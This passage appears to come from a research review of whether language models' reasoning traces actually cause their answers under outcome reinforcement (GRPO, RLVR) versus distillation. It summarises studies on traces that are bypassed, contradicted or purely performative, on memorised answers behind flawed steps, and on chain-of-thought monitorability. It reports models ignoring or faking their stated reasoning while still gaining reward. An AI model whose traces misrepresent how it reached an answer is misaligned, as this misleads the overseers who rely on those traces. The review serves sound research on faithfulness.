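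The algebra is sound, but the step from advantages to probabilities is less rigorous because it treats all correct traces as a single option. In a network, an update changes shared parameters, which alters the probabilities of many traces on many questions. Wen and colleagues also say that the theorem applies only to the questions in training.

### Does the assumption hold?

The theorem depends on the gap between α and β. Wen and colleagues expect this gap to widen as training raises α and lowers β. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a model's biases lead it to correct answers through bad reasoning. The table above suggests a more general problem, since GRPO itself pushes β up whenever an incorrect trace ends in a correct answer.

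Their own training run shows how far β can rise. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, an open recipe based on GRPO, and had a smaller reasoning model judge the traces. After 400 steps, nearly all answers were right on the questions that the model had mastered. The share of those right answers with a correct trace had also risen, but it was still only about 0.7 for the median question. About three traces in ten were therefore still flawed, and since nearly all of them ended in right answers, β was close to 1 and the gap had almost closed. More training on the same questions can't repair those traces, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is right.

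The theorem therefore describes early training better than late training. In the same run, the share of correct traces began to rise within the first 20 training steps, as the theorem predicts. The 0.7 figure may exaggerate the flaws because the judge's instructions counted missing reasoning steps as errors, so some rejected traces may only have been terse.

Other work finds flawed traces behind right answers. *FAPO* (2025) reports that they persist throughout training. Early on they speed up learning, because the model can't yet write fully correct solutions, but later they may reinforce unreliable reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined questions that models fail to learn under RLVR and found that the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout training. If a model almost never writes a correct trace for a question, p is close to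 zero, and the only successes GRPO can reinforce are right answers with flawed reasoning.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes one way β can be high, in which the model recalls the answer and jumps to it without support from the steps. Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer cut the number of such cases from 175 to 50.

All of this evidence concerns whether the steps are valid. Under the theorem, a correct trace would count as a success even if the model got its answer directly from the question. To find out whether training makes answers depend on the steps, researchers have to measure that dependence before and after training.

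### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues made this comparison on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a library of puzzles with automatic checkers. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could follow instructions but had not been trained to write a trace before its answer. They trained it with GRPO on each task, using 20,000 examples and eight attempts per question, and measured CIR and SR before and after training.

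CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, so outcome reinforcement alone did not consistently raise or lower either score. At the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace short hardly changed the probability of the answer. Tasks that started with low scores tended to keep them, with a rank correlation between first and last scores of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

The traces on some low-scoring tasks shrank to almost nothing. In one task, the model has to apply a series of operations to a matrix, such as mirroring it and removing a column. After training, it wrote that it would perform each operation step by step, listed the operations and gave an answer without writing any intermediate matrices. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, a Llama model of the same size ended training with a trace that consisted entirely of "reasoning process here", the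 prompt's placeholder for the reasoning.

GRPO's division by length doesn't seem to explain this shrinkage. When Yu and colleagues trained on five tasks with DrGRPO, a variant that removes this division, the traces were just as uninformative.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. Gains in SR correlated with gains in accuracy at 0.57, but for CIR, the measure that bears on dependence, the correlation was 0.17 and not statistically significant. CIR sometimes rose with smaller accuracy gains too. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56.

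Higher scores on these measures do not mean that the steps are right. One MATH problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues print the trained model's trace for this problem. It is longer and more concrete than the one before training, but in it the model derives the contradiction 0 = 3 and gets 4.5 as the area of a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5).

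### Training the same model without a trace

The most informative result comes from the control described earlier, in which Yu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to answer directly. On the tasks where CIR and SR both ended low, the copy that wrote a trace scored an average of 5.3 points lower than the copy that answered directly. On the other tasks, the copy that wrote a trace scored 18 points higher.

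The argument about advantages predicts this. On the first set of tasks, a model of this size can learn to answer directly at least as well as it does after writing a trace. Useful traces therefore earn little or no more reward than idle ones, and the reward does not favor keeping the steps. On the others, writing steps raises the chance of reward, so training tends to preserve or strengthen their role. The very large improvements in accuracy are also consistent with the argument if they came mostly from tasks that the model could solve only by learning to write out the work.

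Another possible explanation for some of the low scores is that the model couldn't write useful traces for those tasks, so GRPO had none to reinforce. The control can't distinguish this problem from a task that doesn't need a trace, because in both cases the two copies would do equally well. Yu and colleagues' results with a few worked traces before reinforcement (discussed in a later section) suggest that a lack of useful traces was part of the problem.

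The roughly even split isn't a reliable estimate for reasoning models in general. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes but not always solved at the start, and many are short puzzles that a network may be able to solve in one pass. They also limited traces to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use on hard problems. Model size seems to matter, too. Most tasks ended with low scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 7 billion parameters, more tasks ended with a high SR, though CIR was still near zero on some. The MATH result is probably a better guide to problems that require long reasoning, but it comes from a single dataset.

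### Answers that contradict the trace

Questions about pictures are a good test of the mechanism, because a model can often answer them directly from the image rather than by reasoning in words. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, with GRPO on counting and spatial questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone.

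The test uses a separate language model to judge whether the conclusion at the end of the trace matches the answer that follows. Three different judges all agreed on 89% to 94% of cases. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the share of responses with a correct trace that matched the answer generally fell.

Zhao and colleagues point out that this is not a causal test. An answer can agree with the trace without depending on it, but an answer that contradicts the trace's conclusion can hardly have come from that conclusion. A rise in contradictions is therefore still fairly direct evidence that the model was bypassing its stated conclusion more often. The reward did not prevent this, because a correct answer received full reward even if the trace supported a different one.

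A second experiment suggests why the steps had so little effect on the answers. The researchers took five open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, and replaced their reasoning with a line of filler. In 25 comparisons across five sets of questions, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 2.25 points. If a model does as well with filler as with its own reasoning, the advantage of a useful trace is close to zero. But the models became less certain of their answers without their reasoning, so the traces had some effect on the computation even where they had little effect on accuracy.

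Ignoring the trace can even help a model answer correctly. When Zhao and colleagues started the trace with a false statement, the models that stayed most accurate also contradicted their reasoning most often in their answers.

Consistency also declined in a run that included 2,100 geometry problems, where a right answer is more likely to require explicit steps. But these made up only about 4% of the training data, so they could hardly have offset the rest. Results varied with the random seed, sometimes more than with the choice of data, which is a reason to be cautious about changes on any single task, including those in Yu and colleagues' study. Commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves much less often, so the problem is not inevitable, though we can't tell from the study which part of their training explains the difference.

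### When the model can memorise the answers

A model can also do without its steps by learning the answers to its training questions. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, made this easy by training models on as few as eight problems, each of which appeared eight times in every batch. They recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum and how much the model had improved on other problems by then. These are the results for eight mathematics problems:

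| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

The Llama model mastered its eight problems fastest but generalised least to new ones. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each trace contained the information needed to justify its answer and was logically consistent with it. Among correct answers to the mathematics problems, far fewer of Llama's traces than Qwen's passed. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising answers and writing traces that did not support them.

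This test comes closest to checking whether a trace is valid, and it doesn't establish what produced the answer. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model that has already learned all eight answers will be right after any trace, so all its traces have the same expected reward. The pattern was weaker outside mathematics. On science questions nearly all the models' traces passed, and on graph problems Llama did about as well as Qwen. Rahman and colleagues also treat the quality of the traces as something a model has before reinforcement learning. They claim that rewarding answers failed to repair Llama's traces, not that it made them worse.

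Their experiments with wrong labels support the same conclusion. They replaced the correct answers to up to 90% of the training problems with wrong ones. For Llama on mathematics, the training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong labels as with correct ones. Sound reasoning would rarely lead to a wrong label, so the model must have obtained much of its reward in another way. This need not have been memorisation alone. Each replacement was the wrong answer that the model gave most often, so its habitual mistakes would also have earned the reward.

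### Early gains that depend on the data

The evidence for improvement during training comes mostly from tests of verbalisation. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a trace what influenced the model. They added hints to questions and had another language model, the monitor, read the traces and flag the cases where a hint had made a difference. Their score multiplies the share of these cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, so rates of 80% and 75% give a score of 0.60.

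They started from two small models that had already learned to write long traces, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B, and trained each with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of data. These are the average changes in the score:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
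| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The first column probably overstates it, since the best of several noisy measurements tends to be above the starting value even when nothing has changed. The differences between kinds of data are harder to explain as noise. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions lowered its score slightly on science and considerably on code. Scores were highest when the data included instruction-following tasks, in which the response has to satisfy explicit constraints. The correlation between accuracy and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative.

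Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability rose as the models' outputs became less varied, and as both the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt. (Attention is the weight that the network gives to earlier tokens when it computes a new one.) Models whose answers attended more to the trace tended to be less monitorable. A model may therefore get better at mentioning a hint because it reads the prompt more closely, without its answer depending any more on its steps. This would fit with *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the distribution of outputs, not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

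Xiong and colleagues tested dependence directly, and their results complicate this account. They swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace for a different one and checked whether the answer followed. On most tasks, versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability followed the swapped conclusion more. For the smaller model, the relationship varied from task to task. The swap and attention results may be compatible, because copying a conclusion requires attention to only a few tokens, while the attention measure averages over the whole trace. If so, the swap shows only that the answer depends on the last line, which the model could have reached without using the earlier steps.

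The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After 400 steps of training on mathematics, the smaller model's average score was 0.39 with easy problems and 0.21 with hard ones. This seems to conflict with the argument about advantages, since steps should be most useful on hard problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that right answers were too rare for the model to learn consistent patterns of reasoning. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's rewards are as spread out with 2 successes in 16 attempts as with 14. A model that seldom succeeds also has few useful traces to reinforce, which may matter more. The score also measures whether the trace reveals a hint, and a model that can't solve a problem may be more likely to rely on the hint without explaining it.

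All of these gains came from training with accurate rewards. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a wrongly specified reward also reduces monitorability, even when nobody trains on the trace itself.

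## What do direct comparisons of imitation and reinforcement find?

Two studies from 2025 compared distilled models with models trained by outcome reinforcement and reached opposite conclusions. Fu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement, unlike distillation, brings the link between steps and answers closer to the ideal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues concluded that distilled models rely heavily on their traces, while models trained by reinforcement mostly keep the answer they would have given without one. Both teams tested QwQ-32B, which was trained mainly by reinforcement, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Because the studies share these two models, much of the disagreement must come from differences in their measures and tasks.

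### Where reinforcement's advantage comes from

Fu and colleagues gave each model six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. A task counts as an ideal causal chain if random reasoning steps significantly lower the model's accuracy and a misleading remark in the prompt does not. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each met this standard on 83% of tasks. Three distilled models met it on 50%, as did Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that doesn't write out long reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1's training also included SFT on example traces, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement.

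The ideal label combines two requirements, and the groups differ on only one of them. These are the totals across all the tasks:

| Result | Three distilled models (18 tests) | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 (12 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps lower accuracy | 17 | 11 |
| Misleading remark lowers accuracy | 9 | 1 |
| Ideal (steps only) | 9 | 10 |

The reasoning steps affected the answer in almost every case in both groups. The distilled models missed the ideal label mainly because the misleading remark, as well as the steps, affected their answers.

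Because the labels depend on statistical significance, they also hide differences in effect size. Averaged over the six tasks, the remark removed 2.5% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy and 5.3% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's, yet both models have three tasks labeled ideal. The gap between 83% and 50% is uncertain because there are so few tasks. If the 30 labels were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

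A before-and-after comparison avoids the problem of comparing models with different histories. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems for 2,000 steps, and the number of ideal tasks rose from one to four. The effects in this table are percentages of the largest possible loss of accuracy:

| Task | Effect of random steps, before → after | Effect of misleading remark, before → after | Ideal, before → after |
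|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3 → 93.8 | 7.2 → 20.4 | no → no |
| Multiplication | 72.3 → 72.4 | 6.3 → 9.0 | no → no |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 → 72.9 | 13.1 → 0 | no → yes |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9 → 39.2 | 11.2 → 1.5 | no → yes |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1 → 46.0 | 3.8 → 0 | yes → yes |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3 → 27.7 | 3.1 → 1.9 | no → yes |
| Average | 61.2 → 58.7 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 1 → 4 |

On average, the reasoning steps mattered slightly less after GRPO than before. Three tasks gained the label because the misleading remark lost its influence. The effect of the steps clearly shrank on two of them and did not really change on the third. LogiQA's label changed when the remark's influence fell by 1.2 points, but addition kept its label even though the influence nearly tripled.

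Even these averages deserve caution, because the measurements vary widely during training. On LogiQA, the effect of random steps fell from 27.3% to 0% after 200 training steps, rose to 35.0% after 1,000, and fell to 27.7% after 2,000.

Reinforcement did strengthen the role of the reasoning steps when Fu and colleagues started from the base version of the same model, which had no instruction tuning. Over the six tasks, the average effect of random steps rose from 41% to 65%, and that of the misleading remark fell from 56% to 15%. Most of the rise came within 600 training steps and on arithmetic. For addition, the effect of random steps rose from 5% to 98%. The number of ideal tasks reflected little of this change, going from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 2. A base model often fails to follow instructions at all, so GRPO may have been teaching it to write out a calculation and finish with an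 answer. SFT on worked solutions could teach the same thing, and a comparison with the untrained base model can't show which method would teach it better.

### Irrelevant numbers

Fu and colleagues also trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-3B on the same mathematics problems, one by distillation and the other with GRPO. They could have used this pair to answer this question, but they compared the two models only on accuracy and did not replace any steps.

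The comparison used MATH-500 and a variant in which another model had added one or two irrelevant conditions to each problem. One problem, for example, defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The variant adds "given that a = 7 and b = −5", which has no bearing on the answer. The measure is the relative loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy on MATH-500} - \text{accuracy with irrelevant numbers}}{\text{accuracy on MATH-500}}$$

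The distilled copy did better than the GRPO copy on the original problems but worse on the variant. In a separate comparison, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters became more accurate on both sets after further training with GRPO, and the gap between its two scores narrowed. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches spurious patterns and that reinforcement can partly remove them.

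This is good evidence about robustness, but little evidence about whether answers depend on steps. A model that works the 7 and the −5 into its calculation and then reports the result gets the problem wrong because it followed its trace. A model that ignored its trace and recalled the answer to a familiar problem might not be distracted.

Fu and colleagues found that as GRPO training went on, checkpoints with more ideal tasks tended to lose less accuracy to irrelevant numbers. In the run that started from the instruction-tuned model, the loss fell from 39% to about 17% while the count of ideal tasks rose from one to four. Across both training runs, the correlation between the two changes was −0.68 (p = 0.065), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. These values imply about eight data points, probably including the two starting models, for which both changes are zero by definition.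 That would leave six measured changes from two runs. The count of ideal tasks rose mainly because misleading remarks lost influence, so the correlation may show only that a model that learns to ignore one kind of irrelevant text also learns to ignore another.

### The same base model with matched accuracy

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ran a better-controlled comparison, though of a different property. They trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, using either SFT on its worked solutions or a variant of GRPO, with five random seeds for each combination of model and method. Because the two methods led to different accuracies, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

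Three other small models then predicted the trained model's answer from growing portions of each trace, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, they did this less well with traces from models trained by reinforcement than with traces from models trained by SFT. The difference remained after matching for accuracy. There was practically no difference for Qwen.

Sullivan and Koller propose that reinforcement changes a model's language when the model has to discover a new way of solving the task. The Qwen base model already answered about 61% of problems correctly, but it often kept writing and buried the answer under new questions, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma initially solved fewer than one problem in ten, so they had more to discover. The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement were also worse at following one another's traces than the SFT-trained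 ones were, which suggests that the language drifted differently in each run.

The explanation is plausible, but three base models are too few to test it well. The readers may also have favoured SFT because its traces imitate GSM8K's published solutions, and instruction-tuned models have probably seen that style many times. Sullivan and Koller prove that SFT on a fixed dataset limits how far a model's text can drift from human language, while rewarding only the answers does not. They acknowledge that any particular run may not drift. The proof also leaves out standard GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model.

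Sullivan and Koller confirmed in a separate check that their models were using the traces. The readers' guesses, like Yu and colleagues' SR score, measure how well an outsider can follow the steps, so they don't show which training method makes a model depend more on its trace.

### Distilled models change their answers more often

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how much models depend on their traces. They asked each model for an answer before it had written any steps, let it write its trace, and checked whether the final answer was different. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests (LSAT), short mysteries and puzzles (MuSR), and graduate-level science (GPQA). Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 24% for models trained by reinforcement and 25% for instruction-tuned models.

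How strongly this result favors distillation depends on the model's first answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 19% of the common-sense questions right before its trace, about what guessing would achieve with five options per question. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the same base, got 87%. A random choice among five options will differ from any fixed final answer 80% of the time, so a model that starts by guessing is almost guaranteed to change its answer often.

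Accuracy before and after the trace shows where the two shared models differ. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before → after | QwQ-32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 19 → 86 | 84 → 87 |
| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 47 → 78 | 73 → 81 |
| Team allocation (MuSR) | 22 → 89 | 61 → 75 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 61 → 69 | 65 → 71 |
| Object placement (MuSR) | 53 → 54 | 46 → 50 |
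| Analytical reasoning (LSAT) | 37 → 80 | 40 → 93 |
| Logical reasoning (LSAT) | 79 → 85 | 86 → 92 |
| Reading comprehension (LSAT) | 86 → 86 | 85 → 90 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38 → 61 | 40 → 64 |

On the first three sets, the distilled model starts no better than chance and gains 55 points on average, against 8 for QwQ-32B. On the other six, the two models start within seven points of each other, and the distilled model gains 13.5 points on average, against 16.3 for QwQ-32B. So for this pair, the apparent difference in reliance comes from the three sets on which the distilled model can't, or doesn't, answer directly.

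If a distilled model has no direct route to an answer, it needs its trace and can't bypass it. But a model trained always to think first may simply respond badly when asked for an immediate answer. The 87% from its instruction-tuned sibling suggests that the knowledge was available in the base model. However, the distilled model answered 86% of the reading questions immediately, so asking for an immediate answer doesn't always make it fail. Replacing the trace with filler in the usual format, as Zhao and colleagues did with image questions, could test which explanation is right. If accuracy recovered, the model would have needed the familiar format rather than the content of its reasoning.

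Measurements of uncertainty show much the same pattern. Lewis-Lim and colleagues computed how evenly each model initially spread its probability over the options, on a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 an even spread. On the common-sense questions, distilled models averaged 0.59 and models trained by reinforcement averaged 0.13. The distilled models were less certain on every group of tasks except StrategyQA, where they scored 0.46 and the models trained by reinforcement scored 0.72.

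Distilled models' confidence in their final answer also rose more during the trace, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the models needed the whole trace to reach the answer, but they may only be copying a conclusion stated in the last step.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues deliberately used mostly tasks on which earlier work had found little benefit from traces, which favours low reliance on traces in models that can already answer the questions. One exception is the analytical-reasoning section of the LSAT, where test-takers work out which arrangements satisfy a list of rules. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, the two models trained by reinforcement, gained 57 and 53 points there with traces, so at least half of their answers must have changed. The average of 24% therefore depends on this mix of questions and isn't a general rate for reinforcement.

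The groups differ in other ways too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that the distilled models, unlike the others, were not trained on human preferences, and that QwQ-32B's training has not been fully disclosed. Two of the three distilled models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, while both models trained by reinforcement have 32 billion. These smaller models started at or near chance on most tasks, which raised the average rate of change for distillation.

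### When the answer forms inside the model

Interrupting a model to get its first answer is an awkward way to measure commitment, since it may change how the model behaves. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead read the model's internal state after each step of a trace. They used the logit lens, which converts the network's intermediate activity into probabilities for the next token. They treated the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Agreement is the share of steps on which both had happened or neither had. It averaged 62% across nine models and seven sets of questions.

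They compared Qwen2.5 chat models with R1-distilled models of the same sizes. Distillation had no consistent effect on agreement:

| Parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 |
| 14 billion | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 |
| 32 billion | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 |

Most of the drop at 32 billion parameters comes from MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions on which agreement fell from 0.897 to 0.231. Without it, the difference is −0.012. All nine models scored either about 0.9 or below 0.26 on that set. This split seems more likely to come from how the method reads multiple-choice answers than from a difference in reasoning.

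The kinds of mismatch changed more. At 32 billion parameters, the share that Li and colleagues call confabulated fell from 57.6% to 37.4%. In these steps, either the trace or the model's internal answer lags behind the other, and the step hardly changes the internal answer's probability. Replacing the text of the clearest cases left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that many such steps contribute little to the answer. In the same comparison, the share of "contradictory states" rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A step falls in this category when the trace and the internal answer differ strongly on whether the answer has been reached, even if the trace doesn't argue for a different answer. Across the models, this category was strongly correlated (0.94) with early commitment, so most cases probably involve a model that has settled on the answer before writing it down.

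Whether a model depends on its trace is also separate from when it works out the answer. On ProsQA, a task of finding a path through a graph, models scored close to zero when they answered directly and above 94% with a trace. They evidently needed the trace, yet agreement was only 0.04 to 0.37. A model can work out the answer from its early steps and keep writing long afterward.

The comparison also does not isolate a training regime. Li and colleagues note that the process behind the distilled models combines reinforcement, SFT and distillation. The teacher was trained with reinforcement, and the students only imitated the teacher. The comparison therefore tests whether imitating a reinforced model differs from ordinary instruction tuning, and the results on that question are inconsistent.

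Problem difficulty had a clearer effect. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut traces short at many points and measured how often the model could already give the correct answer. Their score discounts cases where the answer already appeared in the trace. On grade-school problems in English, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.57 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 0.53. On competition problems, they scored 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. Part of this drop is simply because both models solved fewer of the harder problems.

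Nemotron-32B, which Liu and colleagues describe as trained by reinforcement, shows the problem noted earlier with truncating traces that contain a lot of checking. It often answered correctly after only a small part of its trace, even on competition problems, but it had usually written the answer by then. Inspection of its traces showed that it often stated the answer within the first fifth and spent the rest checking. Its discounted scores were only 0.11 on the easy problems and 0.02 on the hard ones.

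### Resisting a planted answer

Comparing a distilled model with a version trained further by reinforcement is more direct, because both share the same starting model. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview (OR1), which is the same model with additional RLVR. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace, either by asserting another answer or by adding a plausible argument for one, and recorded how often the final answer followed the changed conclusion.

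The model's answer followed the trace's conclusion less often after reinforcement. The rate fell from 40.8% to 29.9% on GPQA and from 81.8% to 49.6% on questions about global facts. QwQ-32B had the lowest rates of the six models, at 19.5% and 13.4% respectively. Xiong and colleagues infer that reinforcement strengthens the computation a model does outside its trace and makes it less sensitive to what the trace concludes.

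The results allow a more favourable reading. In the arithmetic problem from the start of this report, suppose the trace correctly works out 7, 35 and 29 and then ends with a planted "so the answer is 31". A model that answers 29 has ignored the last line, but perhaps because it followed the other three. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting a false conclusion can improve accuracy when the earlier steps were right. OR1 still responded to the content of the trace. On GPQA, when it could write an explanation before answering, it accepted 28.1% of the conclusions that came with an argument and 14.5% of those that didn't.

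To test whether later steps depended on earlier ones, the researchers inserted a false restatement of the answer options partway through the trace. A model passed if it either corrected the mistake and kept its conclusion, or accepted the mistake and changed its conclusion to match. Reinforcement made almost no difference to the pass rate, which went from 57.8% to 55.9% on GPQA and from 68.0% to 68.2% on the factual questions.

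Three studies have now tested QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and their results fit together better than their verdicts do:

| Measure | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where random steps lower accuracy (Fu) | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Tasks where a misleading prompt lowers accuracy (Fu) | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average gain in accuracy from the trace (Lewis-Lim) | 27 points | 14 points |
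| Follows a changed conclusion, GPQA (Xiong) | 40.8% | 19.5% |
| Passes the test of dependence between steps, GPQA (Xiong) | 57.8% | 58.1% |

QwQ-32B tends to resist an answer that someone else has inserted. This resistance counts as good causal structure in Fu and colleagues' study, which inserts the answer in the prompt, but as unfaithfulness in Xiong and colleagues' study, which inserts it at the end of the trace. A model would be likely to resist in both places if it already favoured an answer before it started writing, as QwQ-32B often does on Lewis-Lim and colleagues' questions, or if it had followed its steps carefully and kept to the result. None of the three studies separates these explanations, and only the first would be a form of bypass.

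In both comparisons that follow an already tuned model through reinforcement, dependence changed little. The average effect of the steps fell from 61.2% to 58.7% in Fu and colleagues' instruction-tuned model, and the dependence between steps hardly changed in OR1. Both models, however, became harder to sway with a planted answer. These averages cover a few tasks and can hide changes in opposite directions, like those Yu and colleagues found across 40 puzzles. Because both models had already been tuned before reinforcement, the results can't be used to rank reinforcement against distillation from the same starting point.

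## Do the steps stay correct when the answers improve?

Someone who reads a trace to check a solution needs the steps to be right, whether or not they produced the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of training methods on this point in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems in two ways. One copy learned by SFT on the dataset's worked solutions. The other saw only five of those solutions, as examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the ones with right answers, and repeated the cycle. Uesato and colleagues call this final-answer RL, although it is SFT on the model's own filtered text. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

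| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer RL | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT, then final-answer RL | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on answers made more mistakes in its steps. The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If only the errors that both annotators saw are counted, the rates are 4.8% and 7.9%. Adding final-answer RL after SFT improved the answers but did not significantly change the rate of step errors, which went from 11.4% to 12.1%.

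In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but it also writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". The calculations in this trace could well have produced the answer, even though the sentences around them are nonsense.

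Uesato and colleagues also trained a separate grader to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. Training the second model on the grader's scores, rather than directly on right answers, cut its rate of wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. The grader also chose the final solution in both cases. Answer labels can therefore improve the steps if they are used to train a grader that scores each step. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may work better in mathematics than in other subjects, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers.

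Solutions that reach the right answer contain wrong steps more often when the problem is harder. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark in which 51.8% of right-answer solutions to olympiad mathematics problems contain wrong steps.

### Mazes with a search that a program can check

Human annotators are slow and disagree with each other. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided them by training models on a task where every line of the trace has an exact meaning. The model receives a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. It must write a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then a path from the start to the goal.

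A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It repeatedly picks the open cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance left to the goal. It moves that cell to the closed list and adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list. The log records each addition to the open list as a "create" entry and each removal as a "close" entry, with the cell's coordinates and both distances.

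The checker replays the trace entry by entry and keeps its own two lists. It rejects a trace that creates a wall cell or a cell not next to the one just closed, closes a cell that is not on the open list, never closes the goal, or can't be parsed. It also rejects a trace if the final path differs from the one the search found. A single error invalidates a trace, even one thousands of tokens long. A path counts as right if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

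The models had about 380 million parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one of two kinds. Wilson mazes, generated by Wilson's algorithm, have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two cells. The other kind has randomly placed walls and often allows several routes.

For each kind, Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on correct traces and another on swapped traces. In the swapped data, every maze kept its own correct path, but its trace came from a different maze. These are the results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind:

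| Mazes | Traces in training | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0% | – |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct path, and they did so more often on longer problems. One model was trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On problems whose correct trace fell in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with 51.8% on problems whose correct trace had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

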